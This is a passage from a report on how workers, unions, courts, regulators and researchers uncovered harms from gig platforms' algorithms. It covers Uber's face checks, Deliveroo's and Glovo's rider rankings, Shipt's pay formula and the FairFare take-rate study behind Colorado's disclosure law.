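To prove indirect discrimination, Manjang had to show that Uber's checks put people of his race at a particular disadvantage and that this had affected him. He did not have to explain why the checks worked less well for them, but he needed to know how other couriers fared, and he could not see their results or his own similarity scores. In February 2022 his lawyers asked Uber for the pass rates of its computer and human checks, the ethnic makeup of its reviewers and details of their training. Uber supplied some material but said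 it had no duty to disclose any at that stage. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, quoted by the ADCU, said that a separate access request also left Manjang without the basic facts about his dismissal.

Uber's records also could not show whether the software was biased. Even if it wrongly rejected Black couriers 8 per cent of the time, a terrible rate, one such courier in 20 would still pass 36 checks in a row. Manjang's clean record in those checks is therefore only weak evidence about how the software treated Black couriers in general.

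The records may also be incomplete. They show about one check every five days, which does not fit his complaint about several selfies a day. His lawyers argued that Uber's log left out attempts after which the app asked him to take another photo. Uber's witness, Carlo Bruschetti, replied that these were not failures, because the selfie was too unclear for a check to take place and the courier suffered no consequences. Even if that is true of each attempt, dark-skinned couriers will spend more time retaking selfies if the software rejects their photos as unclear more often, and a log of completed checks will show no difference. Couriers who had to keep retaking photos would notice the problem long before Uber's analysts did.

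Other drivers reported similar trouble. In 2021 the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange asked Microsoft to suspend Uber's use of its face software, and unions said that seven drivers had lost work after failed checks, according to Biometric Update's *Uber faces more challenges over its face biometric driver ID system*. The ADCU also supported a claim by a second driver, Imran Javaid Raja, and kept collecting reports. These reports make it less likely that Manjang's experience was an isolated case. They are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Uber knew how many checks its drivers had taken or how often white drivers failed, and some locked-out drivers will have kept quiet.

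### What the settlement left undecided

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, or at least to make Manjang pay a deposit to continue, arguing that its records disproved his story. Employment Judge Frazer refused in July 2022. She called the face-check log "only one piece of the puzzle" and said that the tribunal would need full disclosure. Uber asked her to reconsider, and in October 2023 she largely confirmed her decision. Manjang applied to amend his claim three times as Uber revealed more about its process, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*.

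The final hearing, scheduled for 17 days in November 2024, never took place because the parties announced a settlement for an undisclosed sum that March. In the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the regulator's chair, Kishwer Falkner, said that Manjang should never have had to sue to understand the "opaque processes" that affected his work. She also criticised Uber for giving him no warning of the deactivation and no effective way to challenge it.

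No tribunal has therefore decided whether Uber's software or its reviewers rejected Black couriers more often than white ones, whether race affected how often Manjang had to take selfies, or whether the McFly rule was lawful. The pass rates his lawyers asked for have not become public. Uber said it restored his account because the December selfie was unavailable at the time, so it could not confirm the failed check. But it claimed legal privilege over the circumstances surrounding that decision.

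The payment doesn't answer these questions. Uber may have settled because it feared losing, or because a 17-day hearing would have cost more. A settlement can also lead the public to believe unproven claims. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, wrote that "ethnically-biased facial recognition technology led to his suspension", although Uber disputed this and no tribunal had found it.

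Much of what is known about the case comes from two preliminary judgments, issued because Uber tried to have the claim thrown out. If Uber had settled in November 2021, the McFly rule might still be unknown outside the company. Settling was reasonable for Manjang, whose lawyers at Bates Wells point out that the case was still at a preliminary stage after two and a half years. But the next courier locked out over a badly lit selfie cannot rely on the settlement and would have to ask Uber for the same figures again.

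A ruling can also give other drivers a published decision to cite, as an Australian case from 2025 shows. Uber had closed the account of a driver, Mr Hotak, for reasons unrelated to a face check. It reopened the account during the proceedings and, as the Fair Work Commission (2025) records, argued that this left nothing to decide. The Commission disagreed. According to TWU's *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025), it ordered compensation for lost pay because Uber could otherwise reactivate workers at any point in a case and "deny meaningful redress".

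## How Italian unions and regulators exposed rider rankings

Five years before Hotak's case, the food delivery company Deliveroo tried an argument like Uber's in an Italian court. In December 2019 three unions of the CGIL confederation sued it in Bologna over how it decided which riders could book shifts first. Deliveroo scrapped the system on 2 November 2020, before the judge ruled, and said the dispute was over. Judge Chiara Zompì disagreed, because the unions also wanted damages and a finding of discrimination. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* of 31 December 2020 granted both. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) describes it as Italy's first court decision on algorithmic discrimination, and probably Europe's.

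### A score that ignored the reason for an absence

Deliveroo's riders booked the following week's shifts on Mondays. The 15 per cent with the best statistics could open the calendar at 11 am, the next 25 per cent at 3 pm and everyone else at 5 pm, when they could choose only from the shifts that were left. Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. In his experience, a rider could book up to 40 hours at 11 am, 13 to 17 at 3 pm, and one or two at 5 pm.

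Two scores determined a rider's group. The reliability score fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation score depended on how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 pm from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food. Both scores covered the last 14 days that counted as worked.

Suppose Elena and Marco each book 20 one-hour sessions in that period and miss the same two on a Tuesday, Elena because she is on strike and Marco because he is watching football. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, but if reliability is the share of booked sessions attended, both score 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. If the 11 am group requires 95 per cent, both must wait until 3 pm to book. Say each wants 30 hours a week and finds only 15. At an invented rate of €10 an hour, each loses €150 of work in a week, on top of €20 for the missed sessions.

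The software's fault was that it treated Elena and Marco identically, even though she was on strike, a right Italy's constitution protects, and he was taking an evening off for football. Elena's score would have fallen just as far if she had stayed at home with a fever or a sick child. Leaving protected absences out of the count would solve the problem. Elena would then have attended 18 sessions out of 18 and kept her place at 11 am, while Marco would have stayed at 90 per cent.

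Legally, this was indirect discrimination, the same kind of claim Manjang made. The rule looked neutral but put strikers at a disadvantage, and Deliveroo had not justified it. Zompì followed Italy's supreme court in treating union activity as a protected belief. She did not have to find that Deliveroo wanted to punish strikers, though the unions pointed out that it introduced the ranking around the time of the first riders' strikes, in 2017 and 2018.

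Deliveroo answered that its riders were self-employed and free to work or not. It said booking was optional because riders could also log in without a reservation if a session had room, but Prisco said he had never found one that did. Deliveroo also argued that a rider who was ill or on strike could protect her score by logging in and delivering nothing. But the app accepted logins only from inside the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to turn up for work. Cancelling in advance would not have helped either, because Deliveroo would have had time to replace her and the strike would have lost its effect.

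Deliveroo's best argument was that the platform did not have, and was not meant to have, information about why riders missed sessions. Its only witness, Martino Madelli, undermined this by saying that staff did correct a rider's statistics in two situations, when an accident had stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site had crashed. They used a program that simulated attendance at the missed session. Deliveroo therefore already had a way to excuse an absence, and the judge concluded that it had deliberately chosen not to use it for strikes or illness.

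### Winning without the formula

The unions in Bologna could make their case with Deliveroo's standard contract, its website and a few witnesses. The rule penalised every missed session, so anyone who read it could see that it would penalise riders for striking. Manjang needed the company's figures about other workers, because nobody can tell from reading a face-check policy whether the software works less well for Black couriers.

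Italian law also helped, because unions can sue in their own name over collective discrimination when the victims cannot be directly identified. Zompì did not require the unions to prove that any Deliveroo rider was a member, or to present a specific rider who had lost work after a strike. Once the unions had shown facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. No rider had to become a claimant against the company that scored them, although Prisco did give evidence while still working under the system.

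Prisco's evidence mattered most on whether late cancellations affected a rider's statistics. Deliveroo said they did not, even when a rider cancelled just before a session started. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent in July, and that he had fallen from the second group to the third. His scores alone could not show how Deliveroo calculated the statistics, and something else might have caused the drop. But Deliveroo warned on its own website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower a rider's statistics, and Madelli eventually conceded that this was possible through the participation score. The judge held it against Deliveroo that it had never explained the calculation.

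Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that whenever her union proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose future work as well as the day's pay. This harm is hard to find in a company's data because, if the penalty deters riders, few of them strike and few scores fall. The best source of evidence is the riders who decided not to strike, even though they have no bad score to complain about.

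The order came from a summary procedure and doesn't establish how many riders fell to a lower group after a strike or an illness, or how many hours they lost. Zompì awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website, in its riders' help pages and, as an extract, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Individual riders got no compensation from the case, and the ranking was no longer in use, so there was no rule to correct.

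People often get the name of the software wrong. *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* (Fassina, 2021), an article by the head of the CGIL's legal office, calls it "Franck". Deliveroo spelled it "Frank" and told the court that it only assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics. This did not affect the result, because the riders had correctly identified the rule that harmed them, whichever program applied it.

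### The first fines

Italy's data protection authority, often called the Garante Privacy, began looking at delivery platforms before the unions went to court. In July 2019 it inspected Foodinho, the Italian company that runs Glovo's delivery service. Nardocci (2021) sees the regulator's later decisions as following the approach of the Bologna ruling. That may be true of their reasoning, but the investigation started independently.

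In its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* of 10 June 2021, the Garante Privacy fined Foodinho €2.6 million over its management of 19,000 riders, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Foodinho gave riders with a better "excellence score" priority in booking shifts. The inspectors obtained the score's weights, which the Bologna court never had. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* reports that productivity and work in high-demand hours counted for 35 per cent each, customers' ratings for 15 per cent, completed orders for 10 per cent and ratings by Glovo's partners for 5 per cent. To earn the high-demand part, a rider had to choose at least five such shifts in seven consecutive days.

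Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms* lists failures of transparency and security, and a lack of measures to protect riders from discriminatory automated decisions. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) explains that the regulator ordered Foodinho to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate. This order is weaker than a finding of discrimination, and it leaves the checking to the company.

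On 22 July 2021, the Garante Privacy also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). According to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*, Deliveroo had not been open enough about how its algorithms assigned orders or handled shift bookings. The regulator told Deliveroo to check periodically that the algorithms' results were correct and accurate.

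Foodinho appealed, and a Milan court annulled the decision against it in April 2022. Italy's supreme court overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho then failed to bring the case back before the lower court, so the regulator's decision became final more than four years after the inspection. By then Foodinho was using a different score, and the regulator was already investigating the company again.

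### A message to a dead rider

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Glovo. Two days later Glovo sent him an email saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family told the press, and the press reports prompted the regulator to open the second investigation.

Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was a human error. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a manager told an operator to do "as for the others" and disable the account. The operator had to select a reason and chose "other" because the list did not include death. The software then sent its standard message, as it did whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason, so Galassi's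 account would have received it even if nobody had made a mistake. The regulator took the manager's phrase as a sign that Foodinho had handled similar cases the same way before.

The email that upset one family exposed a badly designed message that misled living riders too. It said Glovo had deactivated the account for breaking the rules, and did not mention that the rider might get it back. Yet a rider accused of misuse had six days to reply before Foodinho made the closure permanent, and one blocked over an expired document could upload a new one. The software was sending the message tens of thousands of times a year. In 2022, Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and recorded 53,861 blocks.

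Foodinho argued that data protection law does not apply to the dead. The regulator replied that Italian law lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights, and that in any case the inquiry concerned every rider. The company drafted more specific messages in February 2024 but still was not using them when the regulator decided the case that November.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors visited Foodinho three times between December 2022 and July 2023. They could log in to its systems, export records and compare them with what the company said. The records did not match the company's account on several important points.

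Italian law forbids deactivating riders for declining work, and Foodinho said it never did so. It also said that operators in Italy did not use two of the deactivation reasons listed in its software, "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments". A reassignment is an order that the rider turns down, or accepts and then gives up. But the deactivation records showed that operators had disconnected riders in Italy for both reasons. A rider who lost her account after turning down several orders could have suspected why, but she could not have seen the reason code. Foodinho removed both options in February 2024.

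The company also denied making fully automated decisions, and submitted an expert report as evidence that people were involved. The inspectors found that the database query behind the report had selected only deactivations linked to an operator's email address, which excluded any that the software had carried out alone. This method would have found human involvement in 100 per cent of cases even if people had handled only a tenth of them. The expert also counted 198 manual changes to scores and shifts across Italy in a week, which the regulator thought far too few to show that people supervised the ranking of thousands of riders.

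The Garante Privacy concluded that software alone ranked riders, assigned orders, blocked accounts and made at least some of the deactivations. The regulator accepted that these decisions could fall under the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, but found that Foodinho had not put in place the safeguards that still apply under that exception, including an effective way to contest a decision. Uber, by contrast, lost in Amsterdam because it had automated such decisions.

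The way Foodinho calculated the score made it hard to contest. In Florence, orders delivered now counted for 45 per cent, customer ratings for 33, high-demand shifts for 17 and missed shifts for 5. Foodinho rescaled each part against the other riders in the same city. If the lowest value in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.5 received 2.5 out of 5. Her score could therefore fall because other riders had improved, even if her own work had not changed, and she could not check the calculation without their data. She could see how many customers had given her a thumbs down, but not which orders they were complaining about.

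Foodinho's booking data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with lower scores could not get them, although the company maintained that riders chose their shifts freely. The data supports Prisco's account of being in the last group at Deliveroo, a different company.

Courts were reaching similar conclusions about Foodinho, a competitor of Deliveroo, the only company bound by the Bologna ruling. In November 2023, nearly three years after that ruling, a tribunal in Palermo found that three of the four parts of the score Foodinho still used to rank riders were discriminatory under the same law the Bologna unions had used. It ordered the company to remove the effects. One of the three parts was the penalty for missed shifts, even though Foodinho let riders cancel without penalty until a minute before the start. In March 2024 a court in Turin found that the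 ranking was fully automated.

### Data that nobody was supposed to be using

On 7 July 2023 the regulator received a report about how the Glovo Couriers app handled riders' data. The regulator did not identify the sender or describe the contents in its decision, but the report led to the third inspection, which focused on the app. An outside specialist can learn a good deal about an app by intercepting the data it sends from a phone. This requires no legal powers, but it does not show what the company does with the data afterwards.

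The inspectors found that the app was sending riders' locations to Google Maps and to Braze, a messaging service, outside their shifts. Until 22 August 2023, it did so even when inactive. Foodinho said it did not use the Google Maps data from outside shifts, although its systems received them. Foodinho did not discover that the setting for sending precise locations to Braze was always on until it was preparing its answers to the regulator. Riders, who had been told that the app located them only while they were working, had even less chance of noticing.

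The inspectors also found a second score, called "rating", which Foodinho's representatives could not at first explain. This showed how poorly the company understood the software that managed its riders. The score was left over from an older version of the app, and since 2021 the system had given every rider in Italy the same value, 4.5. The company deleted it in January 2024. No rider seems to have lost work because of it, so complaints would probably never have revealed it.

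A more harmful fault sometimes closed the app during Foodinho's face check, and the system recorded this as a failed attempt, which could block a rider without justification. Riders could see the app close, but only the company could see that it had logged a failure. Foodinho suspended the checks in July 2022 because of the fault and resumed them in stages from February 2023. The regulator objected to the checks themselves because no Italian law allowed a company to use workers' biometric data for this purpose.

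In November 2024 the Italian regulator fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. It also banned any further use of their facial recognition data and imposed other corrective measures, QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports. Foodinho had argued that only the Spanish regulator could rule on a platform owned by its Spanish parent company, and that the case was a "photocopy" of the first. The Italian regulator rejected both arguments because Foodinho itself was responsible for the Italian riders' data and the new inspections covered later events and different practices.

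### Who supplied which facts

The table separates what riders and their families could observe from what became known only through access to the companies' systems or through explanations the companies had to give.

| Fault | Visible to riders or relatives | Visible only from inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveroo's ranking penalised strikers and sick riders | Booking times, falling scores, lost hours | The formula, which the Bologna court never obtained |
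| Message accusing a dead rider of a breach | The message | The software sent it at every change of status |
| Foodinho's score restricted access to shifts | Which shifts were left to book | The weights for each city and how often shifts filled up |
| Deactivations for low ratings or reassigned orders | A closed account | The reason codes, which contradicted the company |
| Location tracking outside shifts | Data leaving the phone, for a specialist | A setting permanently switched on |
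| Crashed face checks counted as failures | The app closing | The recorded failure |

Riders noticed the harm in most of these cases, and inspectors found out how the software had caused it. Inspectors contributed most where the company's account was wrong, because riders can't check a reason code or a database query. But a regulator can do little with its legal powers if it doesn't know where to look. The Garante Privacy had inspected Foodinho in 2019 on its own initiative, but a bereaved family had to draw its attention to the deactivation messages.

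Neither source produced an error rate. The regulator counted 6,369 deactivations but did not estimate how many were mistaken. It also warned that customer ratings may reflect prejudice against a rider, and that scores based on delivery performance can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health. These risks are plausible, but the regulator inferred them from the score's design and did not compare scores across groups of riders.

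## Pay records pooled by workers: Shipt and FairFare

In 2020, workers at Shipt, a US grocery delivery company, began to suspect a pay cut. The app's pay history listed each order and what Shipt had paid for it. By pooling their histories, the workers found a pattern that none of them could have seen from her own pay. They had no help from inspectors who could log in to the company's systems and export the records, as those who examined Foodinho could, and the US has no nationwide right of access like Article 15 of the GDPR.

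### A formula that anyone could check

Shipt, which the retailer Target owns, uses workers called shoppers to collect groceries from stores and deliver them. It had about 200,000 shoppers in 2020. Until early that year, it paid them $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value, according to Calacci and Pentland's *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (2022). A $50 order therefore paid $8.75 before the tip, and any shopper could check the amount.

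Shipt then began moving shoppers to a new algorithm, V2. It accounted for traffic, how busy a store was and other factors, according to Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers’ pay* (2020). Shipt said V2 better rewarded the effort each order took, according to Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights* (2020), but the company did not publish the formula.

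Shoppers compared notes on Facebook and Reddit, according to Slashdot's *Shipt's Pay Algorithm Squeezed Gig Workers. They Fought Back*. Many believed that V2 had cut their pay, but their complaints could not prove it. One shopper reported on Twitter being down $80 after a week on V2, but fewer or smaller orders could also have caused the drop. Comparing notes was also unreliable because Shipt switched shoppers to V2 at different times, in no order that the researchers could find. Some were on V2 in February, while others still had the old formula in October.

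Willy Solis, a shopper from Texas, had organised his co-workers through Facebook, according to NELP, a US labour rights group. He and other organisers began collecting screenshots of pay histories. Volunteers typed each order into a spreadsheet and marked it as V2 if the pay did not match the old formula. This took many hours and left no time to tell contributors what their own records showed.

### The text-message tool

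The organisers and Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports workers' campaigns, sought help from Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT. Calacci built the Shipt Calculator. The organisers chose a text-message service over a website because many shoppers did not own a computer. The calculator opened to all shoppers in mid-July 2020 and worked as follows.

1. The shopper texted screenshots of her pay history to a phone number.
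2. Character-recognition software read the value of each order, the pay, the tip and the date.
3. The program calculated what the old formula would have paid. If the actual pay was different, it labelled the order as V2.
4. A shopper who had sent at least ten orders could text the word "PAY" to find out how many of them V2 had priced, and what she would have earned under the old formula.

One order in the data, worth $170.03, paid the shopper $17.75, exactly what the old formula gives. Another, worth $187.55, paid $14.00, which is $5.07 less than the $19.07 the shopper would have received under the old formula.

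This method compares the pay for each order with what the old formula would have paid for the same order, so a quiet week or a run of small orders cannot be mistaken for a pay cut. But it only works if the old formula is public. If Shipt had always used a secret algorithm, the same screenshots would have shown only that pay varied, because there would have been no known formula to compare it with.

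The software also misread some screenshots. It occasionally dropped a digit, turning a $16 payment into $6, which would look like a $10 pay cut. To catch such errors, the researchers discarded orders where the pay and the tip did not add up to the total payment. That check does not cover the value of the order, and misreading that can create a false gain. If the software had read the $170.03 order as $70.03, the old formula would have given $10.25, and the shopper would seem to have gained $7.50 from V2. The researchers also excluded orders worth more than $500, but that would not have caught this error.

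### How average pay rose while many shoppers lost

By October 2020 the tool had received records of 5,684 orders from 201 shoppers. Calacci and Pentland removed suspect records and anyone with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers. On average, these shoppers earned $0.57 more per order under V2 than they would have under the old formula. But about 41 per cent of them had taken a pay cut that Shipt had not announced, and half of that group earned at least 10 per cent less.

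Both findings can be true if the winners gained more than the losers lost. The table shows this for ten invented shoppers who each complete the same number of orders.

| Shoppers | Old pay per order | V2 pay per order | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $13.00 | $11.50 | −$1.50 |
| 3 | $13.00 | $13.00 | $0.00 |
| 3 | $13.00 | $17.00 | +$4.00 |
| Average of all 10 | $13.00 | $13.60 | +$0.60 |

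In response to the complaints, Shipt said publicly that average base pay would "remain consistent overall, and slightly higher in some markets", according to Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020). The pooled records are compatible with both this statement and the complaints. Average pay doesn't show how the change affected different shoppers, so a manager who looked only at the average would have seen no problem.

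The same shoppers earned less week after week. Calacci argued that if V2 were just bad at estimating effort, the low payments would be spread evenly across shoppers. The pattern makes random error unlikely, but it does not show that the algorithm was faulty. An algorithm that pays for effort should pay less than the old formula for a small, expensive order from a nearby shop, such as a few bottles of champagne. Shoppers who often got such orders would consistently earn less even if V2 worked as Shipt said. The researchers found no link between the lower pay and the state a shopper worked in. They could not test Shipt's explanation because the tool did not collect mileage or time spent in the store.

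The 140 shoppers also did not represent Shipt's whole workforce. Organisers recruited them in forums where people were complaining about V2, and those who had lost money had more reason to take part. If V2 had cut pay for 25 per cent of all shoppers, and those shoppers were twice as likely as others to send screenshots, they would make up 40 per cent of contributors, close to the share in the data. Contributors could also choose which weeks to send. The cuts to nearly 60 people are well documented, but the percentage is not a reliable estimate of the share of all Shipt shoppers who lost pay. The same bias makes the rise in average pay more credible, because a sample with too many shoppers who lost pay would understate it.

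The hourly figures are rougher still. Calacci and Pentland estimated that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips, counting a shift as the time from the day's first delivery to its last. Including breaks and work for other apps understates hourly pay, while leaving out the time spent shopping for the first order overstates it.

### What Shipt's shoppers achieved

Coworker.org published Calacci's findings on 15 October 2020, when Shipt had largely completed the switch to V2. The organisation warned that pay might be getting worse, because 60 per cent of shoppers had earned less in the latest week than they would have under the old formula. One week of data from a small group is weak evidence of a trend, but a tool that keeps collecting records could confirm one. Shipt could also change V2 at any time without telling anyone, so a single audit would soon be out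 of date.

Shoppers announced a three-day boycott from 17 October, with demonstrations at the headquarters of Target and Shipt, and demanded a return to a transparent formula. Shipt does not seem to have agreed. Modern Retail still described V2 as Shipt's pay system in late November, and Calacci and Pentland mention no return to the old formula in their account, published two years later. The project had measured the cuts and told individual shoppers what V2 had cost them, but it gave nobody the power to make Shipt explain or reverse the cuts.

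### Linking drivers' accounts

Calacci later worked on FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' records without screenshots. The project began in June 2023 with a Colorado union that had just failed to get a transparency bill through the state legislature. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) report in *FairFare* that some organisers believed legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Platforms tended to dismiss drivers' stories and screenshots as cherry-picked.

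The union first wanted to study misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. An organiser then suggested studying the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps. Drivers had heard about it from angry passengers who had paid far more than the driver received.

Measuring the take rate requires both the passenger's price and the driver's pay for the same trip. The researchers proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car so that passengers could enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might deactivate the driver, a risk the researchers had missed.

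FairFare instead uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll data. A driver signs in to her Uber account through Argyle and consents to share her data. Argyle then copies her entire trip history and adds new trips daily. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber while another booked rides, and Argyle's figures matched what both saw in the app. FairFare left out Uber's competitor Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not include what the passenger paid.

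The take rate for a trip is:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

If a passenger pays $25 including a $3 tip, and the platform's fee is $6.60, the take rate is 6.60 ÷ 22, or 30 per cent. The calculation leaves out bonuses and refunds for expenses such as tolls. It also does not measure profit. Uber argues that some of its share pays for taxes and insurance.

### What Uber kept

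The union recruited 45 drivers by email, on WhatsApp and at the local airport. Their accounts provided data on 76,625 rides between January 2017 and November 2024. Calacci and colleagues report an overall take rate of 30 per cent. The rate peaked at about 44 per cent in 2021–2022 and fell to about 24 per cent in 2024, before rising again.

Before FairFare showed drivers their own take rate, the share of the fare that Uber kept, they guessed on average that it was 55 per cent and thought 21 per cent would be fair. The actual figure for this comparison was 33 per cent. Drivers were right that Uber kept more than they considered fair, but they greatly overestimated its share. One possible reason is that passengers who mention the price are often those who feel overcharged, so drivers hear about the worst trips.

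Account links prevent a driver from sending only her worst weeks, which was a problem with the Shipt Calculator. They do not make the 45 drivers typical of Colorado drivers, though. Figures for earlier years also come only from people who were still in contact with the union in 2023 or later, a group unlikely to include drivers who quit in 2018 because the pay was poor.

The result also depends on the researchers' decision to remove trips with a negative take rate, which can only raise the average. These trips occur when Uber gives the passenger a discount and pays the driver more than the passenger paid. Suppose a driver earns $15 on each of two trips, and one passenger pays $20 while the other pays a discounted $12. The take rates are 25 per cent and minus 25 per cent, which average zero. Without the discounted trip, the average is 25 per cent. Calacci and colleagues do not say how many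 trips they removed for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The average amounts in the data do not quite fit the headline figure either. Passengers paid an average of $24.71 per ride, including $2.82 in tips, and the average fee was $7.44. Applying the formula to these averages gives 34 per cent, while leaving the tip in the price gives 30 per cent. Averaging the percentages for individual trips could also explain the gap. Anyone using the data to argue for a particular limit on fees would first need to resolve this discrepancy.

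The evidence that Uber keeps a larger share of airport fares is weak. The most common take rate was slightly higher on airport trips than on other trips (28.5 per cent against 27.2), but the average was slightly lower than for all trips. On trips with surge pricing, when Uber raises fares because demand is high, the most common take rate was 38.9 per cent, against 27.2 on other trips. The averages differed much less, at 31 per cent for surge trips and 30 for all trips.

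None of these figures shows that Uber calculated a fare wrongly or broke a promise. Shipt's old formula provided a benchmark, but Uber drivers have no equivalent because Uber now sets fares and pay by algorithm and does not promise them a fixed share. FairFare measured something drivers could not see, and it was up to drivers and the legislature to decide whether it was acceptable.

### How the data reached Colorado's legislature

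The researchers gave Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union of ride-hailing drivers, a first report in October 2023, in time for the 2024 legislative session. The governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 on 5 June 2024. Westword, a Denver news outlet, credits the union with the campaign for the bill.

Calacci and colleagues conclude that FairFare "directly influenced" the law's language, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They interviewed two of the union's officers, who said the data had helped them prepare for negotiations and argue for transparency. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace any phrase in the law to their data, and that the officers may have been reluctant to criticise partners they wanted to keep working with. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union.

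The officers found averages less useful than extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept 80 per cent or more of the fare. When the average take rate turned out to be lower than drivers believed, organisers looked for data that better matched their members' stories. A campaign can reasonably publicise its worst cases, but legislators would also need to know how common they are.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) requires companies to tell a driver a trip's pay, estimated time and estimated distance before she accepts it. After the trip, they must show her on one screen what the passenger paid, what she received and the tip. Passengers must see the price and the driver's pay before they can tip. The law does not limit the share of the fare a company keeps or set minimum pay. A company that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each driver or passenger affected.

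The law also addresses the weaknesses of volunteered data. Twice a year, companies must give the state a representative sample of one in every thousand trips, with the passenger's price and the driver's pay. This sample would show how much of the passenger's payment Uber keeps, including on trips by drivers who don't share data with FairFare. Companies must also report how many drivers they deactivated, how many appealed and how many got their accounts back. These figures are public records, though companies can object to their release and the state must protect drivers' identities.

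### Uber's challenge and the law today

Uber took part in the legislative process but sued three weeks before the main disclosure rules took effect, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). Uber argued that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. On 31 January 2025, Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the law, and the rules took effect the next day.

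Uber then stopped passengers from tipping during a trip and withdrew several benefits from drivers, including the option to choose which part of Denver to work in. It said it had made these changes to comply with the law. Elliott Awatt, a driver and union member quoted in Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*, called them retaliation and said nothing in the law required them. Uber had offered the choice of area only to drivers who accepted a high share of trips, and the law forbids companies to restrict that choice because a driver turns trips down. But Uber could have kept the benefit and dropped the condition. Awatt also said Uber takes "50 percent or more of every trip", well above the average FairFare had found.

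In November 2025, Uber and the state settled the case without disclosing the terms (Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025)). Three days after Uber moved to dismiss its claim, the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics updated its guidance on the law, *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025). The guidance treats all the law's disclosure duties as binding. It also explains that companies may allow tips during a trip if they first show the expected price and pay, so the law did not force Uber to remove mid-trip tipping. The first half-yearly data were due on 1 August 2026.

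### Keeping an outside tool running

Both projects depended on people and services that drivers and shoppers did not control. By 2022, no group of workers had used the Shipt Calculator without the researchers' help, because running it and analysing the results took technical skills. FairFare depends on Argyle, which has no agreement with Uber. If Uber blocked the connection, FairFare would stop receiving trip data. Drivers must also trust Argyle, a company they may never have heard of, with their Uber login, and a court could order the researchers to reveal who took part. Union officers said some drivers remained wary even after repeated requests to join.

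Funding is another weakness. A grant from the Mozilla Technology Fund paid for part of FairFare, but pay algorithms will keep changing after the grant ends. Driver's Seat, an earlier cooperative that pooled gig workers' data, aimed to pay its members dividends from data products. That model could free a tool from grants, but it requires buyers for the data. UberCheats and similar apps had the simpler job of helping individual workers check their own pay, but they did not build a shared record that could reveal a pattern like the one at Shipt.

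FairFare grew after a non-profit news organisation publicised it. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the US had contributed data on over 800,000 rides. This makes the project less dependent on one union, but the contributors are still volunteers.

Colorado's law could make such tools easier to maintain. Companies must keep each trip's price and pay accessible to the driver for at least a year, so a union there could collect the figures even if Argyle lost its access. The union might have to go back to using screenshots, but drivers would no longer have to ask passengers what they paid.

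## An audit of Uber's pay built on access requests

British drivers can demand their own records under the UK GDPR, though they have no law like Colorado's that makes Uber show them what each passenger paid. Worker Info Exchange made access requests on behalf of 258 Uber drivers and shared the results with computer scientists at the University of Oxford. In June 2025, Binns and colleagues published the resulting audit, which covers more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They believe it is the first large audit of an algorithm to rely on access requests, apart from a campaign to work out how Schufa calculates credit scores.

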